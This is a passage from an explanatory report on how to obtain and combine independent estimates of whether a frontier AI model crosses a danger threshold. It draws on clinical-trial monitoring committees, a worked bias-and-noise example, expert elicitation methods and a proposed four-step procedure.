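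The trials that Benjamin and colleagues followed give some reason for doubt. Fewer than half recruited as many patients as planned, and a trial that recruits too few may expose people to risk without answering its question. Most of these trials had presumably passed an ethics review. Benjamin and colleagues recommend that ethics boards ask for evidence when investigators make very confident claims.

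Advisory panels give their opinions later, when a company applies to have a drug approved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invites outside experts to discuss the evidence at a meeting that is usually public, and often asks them to vote. The FDA makes the final decision and can reject their advice.

The specialists who know most about a disease have often worked as paid consultants for companies that make drugs for it. The FDA can allow someone with a conflict of interest to serve on a panel if it considers their expertise necessary. A strict ban would make panels more independent but could exclude some of the best-informed people.

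In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) found that committee members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no such tendency. The study does not prove that the money changed anyone's vote, because companies may hire experts who already like their drugs. It also does not show whose votes were more accurate.

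### How a data monitoring committee works

A data monitoring committee watches a trial's results while the investigators and the company remain blinded. It usually consists of doctors and at least one statistician who have no other role in the trial. They follow a written charter:

1. Before any results arrive, the company and the committee agree on when to examine the data and what results would justify stopping.
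2. At each of these points, a separate statistician prepares a comparison of the treatment groups that only the committee sees.
3. The committee meets privately and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. It normally gives no details that would reveal which treatment is ahead.
4. The company decides whether to follow the advice.

Letting only the committee see the results during the trial protects the trial as well as its patients. If investigators learned that a drug was working better than the control, they might stop enrolling patients who could end up in the control group. If the company learned that its drug was doing worse, it might change the main outcome to one that made the drug look better.

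Stopping rules have to account for repeated looks at the data. When a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. Testing at that level at five equally spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the rate to about 14%. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming method keeps it at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence early on. With five looks, stopping at the first requires a p-value below about 0.00001, and the threshold at the last is about 0.04.

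Committees also use judgment, especially about unexpected harm. The company usually chooses and pays the members, so they are not structurally separate from it. They are protected from its influence mainly because the company does not know the results they are discussing.

### What AI developers could copy

AI developers could not copy all of this, because their employees use new models every day and soon learn roughly what the models can do. But a developer could send the results of its formal danger tests to an outside committee and let management see them only after the committee had recorded its judgment. Management could still disagree, but would find it harder to repeat a test or reinterpret the threshold without anyone noticing.

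Developers could also fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose a model is above a threshold, but each test has a 10% chance of wrongly placing it below. If the errors are independent, a developer that repeats the test up to five times and stops at the first reassuring result has a 41% chance of getting one. A committee could require stronger evidence when there are more attempts, as in the O'Brien–Fleming method.

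Blind grading would be cheaper than a committee. In an experiment on whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack, graders could score the plans without knowing who had used the model. Even graders employed by the developer would then struggle to favour one group.

Blinding can fail if the evidence reveals the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which this had clearly happened, for example because a ceramic material used only in the new treatment was visible on X-rays. A model's writing style could reveal which novices had used it, so somebody might have to rewrite all the plans in a standard form before grading. Even then, the people who finally judge whether the model crosses the threshold will know which model they are judging.

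## Combining the estimates: a worked example

A decision maker may have to choose between estimates with different faults. The developer's may be too low, while an outsider's may be unreliable because the outsider has seen less evidence. An invented example shows when to rely on one estimate and when to average the two. Nobody has measured how large these faults are for a real AI developer.

### Measuring bias and noise together

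Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model crosses a danger threshold. The model either crosses it or does not, so the 20% is the probability an impartial assessor would assign after seeing all the available evidence.

The example measures errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 20% chance gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. This scale is useful for rare events because it makes the difference between 1% and 2% much larger than the difference between 50% and 51%.

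Each estimate equals the true value, plus the estimator's bias, plus a random error that averages zero. Squaring the total error and averaging it over many estimates gives:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the square of the random errors' standard deviation. Squaring the total error also produces a third term, twice the bias times the random error, but this term averages to zero.

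The developer has a bias of −1.0, which divides the odds by about 2.7, so it typically reports a chance of about 8%. Its random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so its mean squared error is 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25. The outsiders have no bias but larger random errors.

| Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Outsider with little access | 0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
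| Outsider with good access | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Average of developer and low-access outsider | −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Average of developer and good-access outsider | −0.5 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

For the last two rows, we assume that the developer's random errors are independent of the outsider's. Averaging the two estimates halves the developer's bias, and the variance of the average is a quarter of the sum of the two variances. For the developer and the low-access outsider, the squared bias plus the variance is 0.25 + (0.25 + 1.44) ÷ 4 = 0.67.

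Replacing the developer with the low-access outsider would make the estimate slightly worse. Separation alone would help only if the size of the developer's bias were more than about 1.09, the point at which the developer's error equals the outsider's (1.09² + 0.25 = 1.44). A developer with a bias of −2.0 would typically report about 3% and have an error of 4.25, so even the low-access outsider would be much more accurate.

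Good access cuts the outsider's error by two-thirds, from 1.44 to 0.49. But a decision maker who cannot get the outsider that access can still reduce the error to 0.67 by averaging the two estimates.

### When estimators make the same mistakes

Averaging helps less if both estimators rely on the same flawed test. If the random errors of the developer and the low-access outsider have a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average rises from 0.67 to 0.82, and with perfect correlation it rises to 0.97.

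Good access may increase the correlation, because the outsider uses the developer's data. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of the developer and the good-access outsider has an error of 0.52, slightly worse than the good-access outsider's 0.49 alone but better than the 0.67 from averaging the developer with an independent outsider who knows little. In this example, good access improves the average even though it makes the outsider less independent.

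If ten employees shared the developer's bias but made independent random errors, their average estimate would have an error of 1.025, only slightly better than 1.25 for one employee, because averaging does not remove the shared bias. Averaging the estimates of ten unbiased outsiders with low access would reduce the error to 0.14 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.79 if each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.5. Real panels of AI forecasters have often erred in the same direction, so 0.14 is probably too low.

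### From an estimate to a decision

Stronger safeguards are worth adding when the chance of a crossing is greater than their cost divided by the loss they would prevent. If they cost a tenth of that loss, the action threshold is 10%. A decision based on the developer's 8% estimate would therefore reject the safeguards, even though the true chance of 20% justifies them.

The next table shows how often each estimator would lead to the wrong decision, assuming random errors follow a bell curve. The last column uses a second model with a true chance of 4%, for which the safeguards are not worth their cost.

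| Estimator | Omits safeguards when the chance is 20% | Buys safeguards when the chance is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 65% | Almost never |
| Outsider with little access | 25% | 21% |
| Outsider with good access | 12% | 8% |
| Average of developer and low-access outsider | 32% | 1% |
| Average of developer and good-access outsider | 23% | Almost never |

The low-access outsider has a larger mean squared error than the developer but is much less likely to omit needed safeguards. Mean squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but a decision maker may care more about one than the other. Similarly, averaging the developer with the good-access outsider reduces the mean squared error a little but nearly doubles the chance of omitting needed safeguards.

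A second estimate is most valuable when the first is close to the action threshold. If the safeguards cost only 1% of the loss they would prevent, the threshold is 1%, and estimates of 8% and 20% would both justify buying them.

A fixed rule also gives the developer a reason to report a low number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn of this incentive and recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. They think companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable.

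Another response to uncertainty is a safety margin. A regulator who knew that the developer's bias was −1.0 could require safeguards whenever the developer reported more than about 4%, which corresponds to a corrected estimate of 10%. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to include a margin for uncertainty, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies often leave it out.

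### Asking experts separately and then together

The Delphi method is a common way to collect expert estimates. The American research organisation RAND developed it in the 1950s. Experts first give their estimates and written reasons separately. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to sway the others. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months, which is long compared with the time between frontier model releases.

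*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. Assuming companies and governments took no additional measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, their average estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

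That interval covers differences among experts but not errors they share. The experts were specialists without forecasting records, some had volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own field, which may have especially worried them. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

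The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years also depends heavily on how much the risks overlap. If all 24 risks were independent, it would be at least 89%. If they were different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be close to 21.5%.

### Weighting and correcting the answers

In Roger Cooke's "classical model", the organiser asks experts test questions whose answers the organiser knows but they do not. For each question, an expert might give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. The organiser gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are narrow enough to be useful. For AI, test questions could concern unpublished results from existing models.

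*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) tested a related kind of weighting on thousands of forecasters in a geopolitical tournament. It gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated their forecasts often. Weighting helped, but correcting the group's unweighted average based on its past record worked about as well as more complicated methods that also used weights. This is not a direct test of Cooke's method, which scores experts on a separate set of questions and also considers the width of their ranges.

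Correction by past record measures how far earlier forecasts were from the outcomes and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. In the example, somebody who knew the developer's bias exactly could add 1.0 to the log-odds of each of its reports. This would reduce the developer's error from 1.25 to 0.25, below even the good-access outsider's. But a developer that expected this correction could lower its reports further, as a transport promoter can when it knows the government will add a standard uplift.

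The correction also needs enough past cases, because a single forecast is not enough to estimate a forecaster's bias. In the tournament, the correction produced nearly all the reduction in bias, but it could add noise to forecasts of more distant events, perhaps because it was fitted to chance patterns.

Simple averaging doesn't require a record of forecasters' past accuracy. Satopää and colleagues found that, among untrained forecasters, averaging improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but lost about 0.02 of this by increasing bias and discarding some information. Bias increased because an average of percentages is often too close to 50%. Averaging on a scale similar to log-odds largely avoided this problem.

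Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds can change a decision. The ordinary average of 1% and 30% is 15.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives about 6%. With an action threshold of 10%, only the ordinary average would justify safeguards. An organiser who chooses the method after seeing the estimates can therefore determine whether the threshold is met.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), separates forecasting errors into three parts. It gives the example of someone predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. With no evidence, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. One who learns the first toss can say 50% if it was heads or 0% if it was tails, which is useful information. One who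 mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise.

They estimated that removing all noise would reduce the tournament forecasters' Brier scores by about half, and that removing bias and supplying the missing information would each reduce them by about a quarter. Training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all helped mainly by reducing noise, even though the organisers had designed the training to reduce bias.

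These proportions may not apply to AI developers because, unlike the tournament's forecasters, they have something to gain from a particular answer. In the worked example, bias accounts for 80% of the developer's error, so training its staff to be more consistent would help little.

Satopää and colleagues suggest giving forecasters the same information before averaging their estimates. The remaining disagreement is then more likely to be noise, which averaging removes. For AI, this would mean showing the developer's evidence to the outside evaluator and the panel before asking for their estimates, and letting the evaluator request evidence the developer did not select.

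### Expert estimates in AI risk models

Since 2025, the research organisation SaferAI has used expert judgment to turn AI test scores into estimates of harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of successfully developing malware without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance of success if it used AI models that could solve increasingly hard tasks from Cybench, the hacking test.

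For each task, the experts made separate estimates, discussed them in small groups and revised them. The researchers averaged the final answers without requiring agreement. The experts thought that the AI models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers had to exclude the answers of two people who had misunderstood the questions.

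*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger SaferAI study, covered nine kinds of cyberattack. It divided the risk from each into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to make estimates for one of the attacks, in which a criminal group holds a smaller company's data to ransom. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

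The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percentage points of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Small differences compounded when the risk model combined the estimates, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

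Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. The figures are still useful because they let critics identify where they disagree. Someone who accepts the number of attackers but disputes their chance of success can change that probability and recalculate the risk.

These risk models can also be wrong because they treat related abilities as independent. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack requires both abilities and there is a 50% chance that an AI model has each. The chance that it has both is 25% if the abilities are independent, but 50% if they always occur together. Jackson and colleagues see a practical argument for keeping risk models simple, since one with ten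 uncertain factors has 45 pairs to consider.

They also warn that a model covering only some routes to harm gives a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound may be enough to decide which safeguard to build first, but not to show that an AI system is below a danger threshold. Showing that may require deliberately cautious assumptions.

AI panelists could make these exercises much cheaper. Lorenz and Fritz tested them by hiding one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity test and asking a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from other agents' scores. Two leading models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when the other agents' average was used as the estimate.

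However, the ranges that the AI panelists considered plausible contained the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Predictions of test scores are also easier to check than predictions of whether criminals will succeed. And if the panelists run on a model from the company under assessment, that company has influenced the estimator in another way.

### A procedure

Developers, evaluators and panels could combine their estimates in four steps.

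1. **Fix the question.** Before anyone sees new test results, the organiser writes down what would count as a crossing, the date, the evidence that would settle the question and the method of averaging. Lorenz and Fritz traced one large disagreement between human and AI panels to an ambiguous question, and the panels' answers became consistent once they clarified it.
2. **Record separate numbers.** The developer, its internal red team, the outside evaluator and the panel each submit a probability, a range and their reasons before discussing them. They can then exchange evidence and revise, but the organiser keeps the first answers. This reveals whether the group moved because of new evidence or because of pressure.
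3. **Publish the disagreement.** The public sees all the first and final estimates as well as the average. If the developer has to remove some of the reasons for security, it can still publish the numbers.
4. **Score the estimates later.** Somebody other than the developer decides what happened and publishes each estimator's score.

Suppose the final estimates are 8% from the developer, 15% from its red team, 30% from the evaluator and 25% from the panel. Averaging them in log-odds gives about 18%, so a decision maker with an action threshold of 10% would require safeguards. If the other three estimates were weighted equally, the developer's would need about 80% of the total weight to bring the average below 10%. Readers can then consider whether the developer deserves that much trust, without agreeing on exact weights.

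The fourth step will be weak for the thresholds themselves, because too few cases resolve. Suppose a developer reports an 8% chance for each of ten models, while the true chance is 20% for each. There is a 38% chance that at most one model crosses, which would be consistent with the developer's reports. An 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level would require about 50 models. At five models a year, that would take ten years, and the developer's staff and methods would have changed by then. By contrast, the comparisons in the geopolitical tournament used 87 to 191 questions.

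Estimators can build a track record faster by also answering smaller questions, such as whether a model will complete a named hacking task or whether an outside team will defeat a safeguard within two weeks. An organiser could collect 50 such answers in a few months. A good score would not prove that someone can judge catastrophic risk, since scores on smaller questions had almost no relationship to judgments of catastrophic risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Some of the questions should affect what the developer must do, because a developer may forecast honestly when nothing depends on the result but still skew the estimates that matter.
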